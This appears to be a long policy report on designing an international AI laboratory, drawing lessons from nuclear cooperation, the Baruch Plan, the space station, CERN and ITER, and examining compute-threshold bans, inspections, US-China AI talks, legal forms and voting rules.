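In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits with their American counterparts from Los Alamos and Livermore. The Russian laboratories were in closed cities that had not appeared on Soviet maps. The next year, scientists from Los Alamos and the Russian city of Sarov used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields and studied how materials behaved inside them.

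They shared data and experimental methods, and later worked together on guarding and counting plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They did not share warhead designs, and each side kept visitors away from its most sensitive buildings. Scientists on both sides knew enough about weapons to recognise questions they shouldn't ask.

The laboratories' joint programme to protect nuclear material started with about $2 million in 1994, but American spending on nuclear security in Russia eventually ran into the billions. Russian security services increasingly restricted visits in the 2000s. Russia ended most of the joint security work after 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, and in 2016 it suspended a 2013 agreement with the United States on nuclear research.

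This is an encouraging precedent for rivals who want to start small. The scientists started with physics that neither side considered dangerous to share, then used those contacts to work on a danger that worried both. But Russia was unusually poor and open in the 1990s, and its government needed help to pay its scientists, which China does not need today.

The International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills to a country that wanted a bomb. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set it up in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994.

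The foreign governments contributed money and contacts with their own scientists, and the people they paid contributed expertise and research results. The projects excluded weapons designs, and the host governments had to approve each project. The centre spent more than $800 million over about two decades. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave and completed its withdrawal in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, where it still works with other countries.

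Russia's departure shows a weakness of arrangements in which one side mostly funds the other. They can do a lot of good during a crisis, but the recipient may find them humiliating or unnecessary once it recovers. To keep China as a member for decades, a joint AI institution should have Chinese money and leadership from the beginning.

### Why the space station survived

The United States invited Russia to join its planned space station in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work. The current agreement dates from 1998 and also includes Canada, Japan and 11 European countries. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000.

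The partners in the International Space Station share the station, its crew time and the technical information needed to connect the parts and operate them safely. They don't have to share information if doing so would break their export laws, and they are allowed to protect detailed design and manufacturing data. For example, an American engineer needs to know the shape and strength of a Russian docking port, but not how to build the rocket that carried it there.

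Estimates of the International Space Station's total cost usually range from $100 billion to $150 billion, most of it paid by the United States. Russia's funding problems delayed one essential module by about two years. After the United States retired its space shuttles in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft until 2020, eventually for around $90 million each. Cooperation continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. NASA has planned to retire the station around 2030.

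The International Space Station survived partly because neither Russia nor the United States could easily leave with its own part. The Russian section has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of its electricity. By contrast, a country that has copied a model's weights can leave an AI project and keep the model.

A joint AI project could create some of this dependence artificially. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after all the parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. This could stop one member from using the shared cluster alone. It wouldn't stop a member from running a finished model on other chips, so the partners would also have to control the weights.

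The station's history also shows that an excluded country may go ahead alone. China never became a partner, and since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. The ban may have protected some American technology, but China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews on it continuously since 2022.

### What the United States and China have agreed

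In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry said the "China-US AI Dialogue" would cover AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the result in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

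The governments don't seem to count their meetings the same way either. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had already taken place during trade talks in the United States, Global Times reported on 24 September (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Yeni Şafak, the American administration treated the November talks as the first. The difference may only be one of labels, but the Chinese account places AI within trade negotiations, while the American account gives it a separate start.

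American officials gave the most detail about the topics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

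Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggested three subjects for the November meeting in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which Wallstreetcn republished. The two sides could agree on what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report them, and bring more countries into the discussion. The warning channel would be of little use without the first two. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would need to know within hours whether the incident had to be reported and whom to call.

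When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Three days earlier, the United States had introduced new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China had objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would check it.

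The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue that their governments had promised for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether it went ahead on the 27th.

None of these accounts of the agenda mentions joint research. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* didn't expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. One of them, the former American official Chris McGuire, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

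The planned exchange on testing is the closest thing to joint research, and it could grow as the work between the weapons laboratories did. For example, an American and a Chinese institute could each test the same open model for its ability to break into computers, then compare their methods and scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn whether they mean the same thing by "dangerous". This would be a very small start, but the two countries are far from ready to share a laboratory.

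### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also proposed an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested that city for its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to other Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November.

China wants the organisation to help countries cooperate on AI development, coordinate their rules and reduce the gap between rich and poor countries. It could therefore host training programmes and shared technology, but it would not necessarily be a joint research laboratory. At the end of 2025 it was still in preparation, and its progress since then is unclear. A government that receives an invitation should ask for the charter, the list of members and the research budget before treating it as a research institution.

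The proposal could appeal to countries that a club of American allies would leave out, because they might get training, access to Chinese models and a say in the rules. But if the United States and its allies stay away because they don't trust the host, the organisation could become the centre of a rival club, even if its membership is formally open to all.

### How Europe could lose a capable partner

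Membership rules can also exclude a friendly country with a lot to offer. Switzerland was in this position in early 2025, after the European Commission warned that its "CERN for AI" was normally for EU countries.

At the time, Switzerland had the world's seventh most powerful supercomputer, two leading technical universities and talent that had attracted Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI researcher Andrea Rizzoli told Swissinfo that Switzerland and Britain were among the European leaders in AI research. Neither is in the EU, so a strict EU-only rule would exclude both.

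The reasons were mostly political. Talks on a broad agreement between Switzerland and the EU had broken down in 2021, and Swiss universities had only just regained access to European research programmes. Swissinfo also reported that the EU excludes non-members from some strategic fields, such as cybersecurity, and Rizzoli feared that AI could become another. The Swiss government had also not yet started talks with the EU about a role in the project.

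Switzerland's exclusion was never certain. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that campaigns for a European CERN for AI, said that Switzerland still had a chance because the EU had not chosen the sites. In November 2025, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on Swiss participation in EU research programmes. The agreement makes cooperation easier but doesn't guarantee Switzerland a place in every project that the EU considers strategic.

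The EU has a stronger case for setting conditions on Swiss membership than for banning it. Its preference for its own members is understandable, since EU members pay into its budget and its courts can enforce its rules on them. But it could require Switzerland to pay its share, meet the same security standards and accept a court or arbitrator for disputes. It could also keep a few sensitive projects for EU members and open the rest.

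A founder can assess any applicant the same way, by asking what the country would contribute, what it could steal or block, and what it would do if turned away. Switzerland would contribute a great deal and pose little danger, so the EU would mostly hurt itself by refusing it. China would contribute even more but pose a much greater security risk, and it would certainly continue alone if refused.

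## Deciding whether to forbid the same work elsewhere

A treaty that creates a joint laboratory binds only the states that sign it. Even in those states, companies can keep building the same technology unless a national law stops them. CERN has managed without a ban because a particle collider costs so much, and earns so little, that few governments want a rival one. But several companies already fund their own frontier AI models and expect to profit from them. A joint AI laboratory would therefore have competitors from the start, and one capable competitor is enough to restart the race to develop AI.

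An exclusive project combines a joint laboratory with a ban on the same work elsewhere. The ban lets the laboratory spend another six months on tests without anyone lawfully overtaking it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue in *Taking control* (2023) that a worldwide cap on compute would let a joint project study very powerful systems without being drawn into a race. The laboratory also makes the ban easier to accept, because states that give up their own projects get a share in the joint one.

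### The Atomic Development Authority

The United States proposed an exclusive project for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department needed a policy to present to it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee that drafted the policy. Their consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

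The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains why its consultants gave up their first plan, which was to outlaw atomic bombs, leave atomic energy to each state and send inspectors to check. Much of the work needed for a power station is the same as the work needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. A single plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and wouldn't know to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

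The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work. It would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material, and do research on both peaceful and military uses. States could still run power stations, using fuel from the Authority and under its inspection. Inspectors would have a much easier job, since a secret uranium mine would break the rules whatever the uranium was for. The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb or run a reactor on a large scale without uranium.

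According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants also planned to spread the Authority's plants across several countries so that, if it collapsed, no state would suddenly be far ahead. But the consultants wrongly believed it was possible to "denature" the fuel the Authority gave to states, making it useless for bombs.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

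President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch used his power to change it. The version he presented in June 1946 promised swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, as The Spectator (1946) reported. Under his version, the Soviet Union could not use its veto in the UN Security Council to block a punishment.

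Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead.

| | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns everything from the mines onwards | The Authority runs the dangerous plants, but private companies can mine and refine | States keep their plants and promise not to make bombs |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a staged process | The same, but the process begins with a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months |
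| Cheating | Early warning, so that other states can respond | Swift punishment without a veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The argument over the veto drew a lot of attention. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* describes delegates privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic". The clause also mattered less than he thought. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond however they liked, even by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council would stop them.

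The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing, and the United States would go on making bombs in the meantime.

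In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was useless without the Soviet Union, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Competing explanations of the failure

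The evidence suggests that Stalin would have rejected even a better offer than Baruch's. He had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945 and didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This weakens the explanation that Baruch ruined a good plan because he knew little about atomic energy, brought in friends who knew no more, and praised the veto clause so loudly that he could hardly drop it later.

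American support was weak too. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had far fewer soldiers in Europe than the Soviet Union did. They also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union caught up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviets lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to do so soon.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. The Americans would have felt safe only if inspectors could look almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, but they would also have found the targets for an American attack. A better negotiator or a fairer timetable would not have solved this. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal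 strength.

A few people wanted to impose the Baruch Plan by force. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the plan or have its nuclear plants destroyed with atomic bombs. Truman never tried this, and he had too few bombs and too little information about where the plants were. Anyone who proposes a ban on AI development faces the same problem of what to do about a state that refuses. Without penalties, a ban would restrain only those who would have behaved well anyway, but enforcing it with air strikes could start a war.

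*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys how AI researchers use this history and finds that they mostly treat it as a warning. AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Private companies develop it all over the world, and a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A state that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, but better AI has no obvious point where it stops being useful. The public had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

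In other ways, AI might be easier to restrict than nuclear weapons. Brundage argues that its supply chain is unusually concentrated, since the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential for making advanced chips. North Korea built nuclear weapons with comparatively little money, but nobody could build that machine so cheaply.

### From Dewey to MAGIC

Daniel Dewey's joint project, which would have sole rights to "hazardous" AI development, is the AI proposal closest to the Baruch Plan of 1946. If it followed that plan, its own inspectors would check that nobody else was doing the same work. Hazardous AI work would be harder to identify than nuclear work. The plan's Atomic Development Authority could have looked for uranium, but the same computer can train a harmless model one month and a dangerous one the next.

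Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, try to solve this with a compute threshold. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. In one version, governments would also closely monitor training runs above a lower threshold. Everyone could still build specialised AI below the limits.

Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. The companies could do this because they already track how much computing power their customers use. Later, the members would keep a register of advanced chips and stop selling chips, designs and chip-making equipment to states that refused to join or broke the rules. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. All members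 would share the benefits, but only a small group of vetted scientists would work on the most advanced models.

The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is low. A thousand H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, could reach it in about a month at 40% of their top speed. Meta used nearly 40 times as many operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that government institutes tested in 2024. MAGIC would therefore have to control what people do with models they have already downloaded, or accept that some dangerous models are already outside its control.

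Other proposals also limit the joint laboratory itself, which is useful because a laboratory with a monopoly can still be reckless. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two. Tolga Bilge would reserve runs above 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the limits on risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory would take over when the risk was no longer "tolerable", and nobody could continue once it was "unacceptable", at least until better safeguards existed.

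### Halting without a monopoly

Some proposals since 2025 combine research with the power to stop dangerous projects but leave development to more than one organisation. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty requiring developers above a compute threshold to let auditors examine their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risk was too high. Belfield's package from the same year combines his American-led partnership with an inspection agency and a treaty against the spread of dangerous AI. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for research, so it would not bind anyone yet.

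Brundage would also start without a ban. In his plan, companies and countries first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and finally on the most capable models. They join gradually so that no member takes a large risk at any one time. For example, one company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Some promises would take effect only when enough others had made them. The United States would ideally lead at first, and Brundage hopes that every country will eventually take part.

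Competing with this project might be illegal, depending on how far the coalition had got. Until it was illegal, the coalition's members would watch outsiders through espionage, records of chip sales and other clues, such as a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

| Proposal | Who has to obey | How members check | Who controls the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | All states, if it follows the Baruch Plan | The project's own inspectors, as in 1946 | The joint project |
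| MAGIC | Member states and the companies in them, with export controls on others | Cloud companies, a chip register and mutual checks | The member states, through one secure laboratory |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers above the threshold in member states | Audits under a network of safety institutes | The companies that build them |
| Belfield | States that sign the treaty | An inspection agency | The United States, with its partners |
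| Brundage | At first, only those that join | Intelligence work and chip records | The coalition, with wide approval for major decisions |

### One laboratory instead of many

The most serious objection to a monopoly is that whoever controls it may become too powerful. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could worsen the concentration of power. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but dividing the right to make decisions about it. The riskiest decisions would need approval from more groups, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, so that a country with a secret project couldn't use its vote to slow the laboratory down.

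These rules would help against an ambitious director but would do less against a host government that sent soldiers into the building. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. The planners of 1946 preferred to spread nuclear plants across different places, which would be riskier for AI because model weights could leak from any site. The members could instead divide the chips among several countries and use the shared approval keys that Belfield describes.

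Several competing laboratories create several points of failure, which partly answers another worry, that one laboratory would be a single point of failure. To use invented numbers, suppose each of five companies independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then almost 10% a year. One laboratory as careful as each of those companies would reduce it to 2%, and would have to become about five times as dangerous before the monopoly made things worse. That could still happen if nobody outside the laboratory understood the work well enough to notice mistakes.

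The monopoly may also choose the wrong scientific approach and have no rival to prove it wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and that people outside it could continue safety research on smaller models. This would partly solve the problem, but outsiders would hear about some discoveries late or never, because publishing them would undermine the ban. For example, if MAGIC learned how to get the same abilities from a much smaller model, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to evade the ban.

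### Cheating that nobody sees

A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. In 2023, the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Inspectors could watch a group of that size. But if better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a cheat could do with 125 chips what used to take 1,000, and the smaller number would be much easier to hide.

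Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. Miotti and Wasil suggest a yearly review, while Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. But each reduction brings more universities and ordinary businesses under the ban, so it will meet more resistance. Eventually the threshold might cover more computers than inspectors could check properly.

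Inspectors also need to find a secret project before it finishes. If they have a 50% chance of discovering it in any given year, a two-year project has a 25% chance of finishing undetected, and a six-month project has a 71% chance. Oppenheimer's group wanted warning signs early enough for other countries to respond. Early warning is a better test of an AI inspection system than whether it eventually catches every cheat.

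A monopoly also increases the potential gain from cheating. If many laboratories are working at the frontier, a secret project gets at most a small lead, but if the only lawful laboratory has paused for two years, the same project might take first place. Members would therefore need a plan for responding if they discovered such a project, including whether the laboratory should speed up.

### Whether states would agree

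MAGIC's designers say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically possible. One is hard to imagine now, given how little the United States and China have agreed on.

Events in 1946 give some reason not to dismiss the idea. Seven months after Hiroshima, officials in the United States, then the only nuclear power, were proposing to hand its nuclear plants and eventually its bombs to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe think such radical plans become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel normal politics has failed. They also warn that support for these plans can be cynical and disappear quickly. Founders who want an exclusive project should work out the thresholds, inspections and penalties before a crisis, because governments may be willing to listen for only a few months.

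Partial measures are more likely to succeed in the meantime. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

### The laboratory and the inspectors

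Some people who worry about AI disasters would drop the laboratory altogether. They see a "CERN for AI" as a distraction from international limits on dangerous AI and an inspection agency to enforce them. In their view, governments might fund another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety, but are least likely to agree to the version that would help, a halt combined with a merger of the leading companies. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Politicians may also choose the laboratory to avoid the harder decision of a ban, because a joint project is more pleasant to promise.

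This criticism is fair when applied to many of the European proposals. A laboratory and an inspection agency would also compete for the same ministers' attention and for the few experts who understand frontier models. But the criticism is much weaker against an exclusive project, which can't work without inspectors. Those inspectors would in turn need researchers. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* argues that the people enforcing the rules must be at least as inventive as those trying to evade them. An AI inspector who has never trained a large model may not notice when a developer has split one forbidden run into ten smaller ones.

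The two don't need to be the same size, however. The IAEA analyses samples in its own laboratories without running the world's reactors, and an AI agency could have a modest research team that studies ways to cheat. The agency could also open before a ban is agreed. The IAEA opened 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the critics would agree on limits before creating the institution. A founder who wants an exclusive project should build the inspection agency first, since the monopoly would be worthless without it and the agency would be useful even if the monopoly never came.

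### When a monopoly is worth its costs

The case for a ban depends heavily on what makes AI dangerous. If the danger comes from one group having a better system than everyone else, a joint project with a large lead may be enough without a ban, because a small outsider can't do much against it. Brundage mostly takes this view. But if any system above a certain level can cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a virus that nobody can stop, a lead doesn't protect against an outsider who reaches that level later. Brundage thinks stronger AI could help build defences against such dangers, but admits that some may remain however good the defences are. A ban makes most sense for the dangers that remain.

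The ban also needs to rest on something that inspectors can measure and cheats can't easily replace, and chips may serve this purpose for now. Every state that could soon build a forbidden system has to take part, or at least depend on members for its chips. Members also need a plan in case the institution collapses, so that no country loses everything by having trusted it. If any of these conditions is missing, audits that can pause a project are a better choice, because they concentrate less power and do less damage if they fail.

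Even a well-designed monopoly can weaken over time. One warning sign is a threshold that stays the same for years while training methods improve, and another is a growing list of exemptions for military work. The laboratory may also start to behave like the companies it replaced, with members setting deadlines for results and the director cutting tests to meet them. The most worrying sign is governments building large data centres and refusing to let inspectors in. There is a precedent in the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy, during which the United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on their bombs.

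## Choosing the legal form, the voting rules and the funding shares

Founders who have settled the aim, the members and the question of a ban still need a legal body that can hire researchers, sign contracts and own computers. They also need rules on who pays and who decides. Governments have tried most possible arrangements in other fields, so there is plenty of evidence about how long each takes and what tends to go wrong.

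### Four legal forms

A treaty organisation is the most independent form. Governments sign a treaty, parliaments usually have to approve it, and the new body gets its own staff rules, tax exemptions and protection from most lawsuits in its host country. CERN and ITER work this way. The treaty takes years to negotiate and is hard to change. For example, every member must accept an amendment to CERN's convention before it takes effect.

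States can also set up a company or foundation under one country's law and own it together. The European XFEL, a large X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company whose shareholders act for their governments. Company law already has rules on accounts, directors and bankruptcy, so the founders have fewer rules to write. They can still take a long time to agree. Germany decided in 2003 to build the laser with foreign partners, but they didn't found the company until 2009. Removing a shareholder is also hard. Russia, which held about a quarter of the XFEL, remained a shareholder after German institutes broke off cooperation with Russian ones in 2022.

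A university or national laboratory can host the centre and employ its staff, as Norway's energy institute did for the Halden reactor. The host already has buildings, lawyers and a payroll, so work can start quickly. But the other members depend on the host's laws and practices. At JET, a European fusion experiment near Oxford, staff on British contracts earned much less than colleagues on European ones. The staff on British contracts sued over the difference and won in 1996.

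The lightest form is a network under a memorandum, a written understanding that members usually can't enforce in court. This can be enough even for very ambitious science. ATLAS, one of the main detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, involves roughly 3,000 scientists from about 40 countries. Their institutes promised parts and staff in memoranda, and an institute that broke its promise would risk its place in the experiment. The network of government AI institutes has no shared machine, so a member that does little work loses little.

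| Form | Time to set up | Who is in control | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Several years | Member governments, through a council | The rules are very hard to change |
| Company or foundation owned by states | Months if the states already agree, otherwise years | Shareholders or trustees | An unwanted partner keeps its shares |
| Hosted centre | Months to a year or two | Mostly the host, within an agreement | The host's government changes its policy |
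| Network under a memorandum | Weeks to months | Each participant, over its own staff and money | Nobody can make a participant deliver |

The times are rough judgements. Founders can also combine the forms. At CERN, for example, a treaty organisation owns the collider, while a looser network runs the ATLAS experiment.

### How CERN got its convention

In December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie suggested in a message to a conference in Lausanne that European countries share a research laboratory. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, to support regional laboratories. European governments discussed a plan in Paris in December 1951. In February 1952, eleven of them signed an interim agreement that created a temporary council, the *Conseil Européen pour la Recherche Nucléaire*, which gave CERN its name.

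The temporary council let the founders hire designers and choose a site while diplomats were still writing the permanent treaty. It picked Geneva in October 1952, and the canton's voters approved the choice by more than two to one in a referendum the following June. Twelve states signed the treaty that summer. Digging began in May 1954, four months before enough parliaments had ratified the treaty for it to take effect.

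CERN therefore took just under five years to get from the first proposal to a permanent legal body, and ten years to get its first world-leading accelerator, which started in November 1959. On the same schedule, an AI laboratory proposed in January 2027 would become a permanent legal body in late 2031 and get its main computer at the end of 2036. Physicists could wait that long because the particles they study don't change, but AI changes quickly, so an AI laboratory would need a temporary arrangement to start work sooner.

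The states could agree partly because they gave up little. Large accelerators were too expensive for most of them, and they wanted to stop their best physicists from leaving for the United States. The convention ruled out military work and required CERN to make its results available to everyone. No government expected to lose a war or an industry because of CERN's research. Members could also keep their own accelerators, and several did.

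### One country, one vote

Each CERN member state's share of contributions is roughly its share of the members' combined net national income, averaged over three recent years. Together the members pay about 1.2 to 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Germany contributes about a fifth of this and Bulgaria less than half a percent.

Each member country has one vote on the council. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, but a budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member needs unanimous approval. If all 25 members vote, 17 can adopt a budget. The 17 smallest contributors, who together provide less than a quarter of the funding, could therefore outvote the eight largest, though they have good reasons not to.

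In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 member states were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and the United Kingdom, which together paid more than a third of the budget, held out. They thought France and Switzerland should pay more because the laboratory spends much of its money around Geneva. The other members did not want to build the collider without them, so the council waited. In December, after the host countries had offered extra contributions, it approved a slower plan with a tighter budget. Two years later Germany, short of money after reunification, got the members to cut contributions again.

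Large contributors still had power under equal voting because they could threaten to withhold money. But Germany and Britain had to bargain for what they wanted and had no formal veto over routine decisions.

CERN's convention also lets members opt out of a supplementary programme, in which case they don't pay for it and can't vote on it. In 1968 Britain declined to join a plan for a much larger accelerator but remained a member of CERN, and it joined the project after engineers found a cheaper design. An AI institution could use the same rule to run a safety programme for all its members and a separate frontier-model training programme for those willing to pay for it.

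### ITER and the Cold War

ITER is a better guide to cooperation between rivals. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Ronald Reagan that their countries work together on fusion, the process that powers the sun. The Soviet Union, the United States, the European Community and Japan began designing the ITER reactor together in 1988.

The partnership continued after the Soviet Union collapsed but moved slowly. The United States left in 1999, after Congress objected to the cost, and returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined. India followed in 2005. The members took about 18 months to choose between sites in France and Japan. They chose France, but Japan received a larger share of the jobs and contracts than its share of the funding, the right to nominate the first director, and European money for fusion research in Japan.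 All seven members signed the agreement in November 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit.

The European Union pays about 45% of ITER's construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. All seven pay about 90% of their share in kind, by making components at home and shipping them to France. Governments like in-kind contributions because the money goes to their own companies, which learn how to make parts for future reactors. For example, six members made superconducting cable for the largest magnets, although one or two factories could probably have made it more cheaply.

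ITER's members agreed in advance on a fixed credit for each component. A member that delivers the component gets the credit, whatever it spent. This protects the others if one member's factory goes over budget. It also means nobody knows ITER's total cost, because not all the members publish what they spend. In 2018, the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, about three times the figure ITER's management used.

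| Plan made in | Planned start of operation | Approximate construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | €25 billion |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because prices have risen since the first estimate and, under the 2024 plan, the reactor would be more complete when it starts. But experiments with deuterium-tritium fuel, the fuel that matters most for energy, have also been delayed from 2035 to 2039.

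### What the reviews of ITER found

William Madia, a former director of American national laboratories, led an official review of ITER's management in 2013. His team found weak leadership, too many senior managers, slow decisions and a schedule that few people believed. The central organisation was responsible for the whole reactor, but each member bought components through its own agency, which answered to its government. If the director wanted to change the shape of one part, several agencies might have to change their own parts, and they could argue for months about who should pay.

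In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the expected cost of the American contribution had grown from about $1.1 billion to about $4 billion. Officials had made the first estimate before engineers finished designing the components, and delays at the central organisation then added to the cost.

A new director, Bernard Bigot, took over in 2015 with more authority over technical decisions and a reserve fund to pay for changes. The project improved, but some components already had defects. Engineers found that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel didn't match precisely enough to weld together, and that cooling pipes had cracked. In 2022, the French nuclear regulator also stopped part of the assembly until it received more safety information. The treaty didn't exempt the project from such an order, because the members had agreed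 to respect French law on nuclear safety.

ITER has done rather well at keeping rivals working together. All seven members remain, including Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But founders who want an AI laboratory to build something quickly should avoid ITER's division of labour, in which members supply the parts. Chips are standard products, so they are easier to contribute than hand-built magnets, but a thousand chips in Finland and a thousand in Italy don't form one cluster of two thousand. The director should be able to decide what equipment the laboratory needs and have enough cash to buy whatever the members fail to deliver.

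### How a large payer can gain a veto

In a hypothetical example, five states found a laboratory with a budget of €100 million a year. State A pays €30 million, B €25 million, C €20 million, D €15 million and E €10 million. They get votes in proportion to their payments, and important decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If A objects, the other four can still go ahead with their 70%, so no single state has a veto.

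A year later, the chips cost more than planned and the budget rises to €120 million. Only A offers to pay the difference, so it now pays €50 million, almost 42% of the total. The other four have just over 58% of the votes and can no longer reach two-thirds without A, so A has a veto that nobody decided to give it.

A could have gained a veto for less. With an extra €5 million, it would pay €35 million out of €105 million, which is exactly a third, and the others could still just outvote it. Any extra payment above €5 million would give it a veto. On a budget of €100 million, this is a cheap way to gain the power to block the director's appointment, the admission of new members and every future budget.

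The next table compares five rules for the same states.

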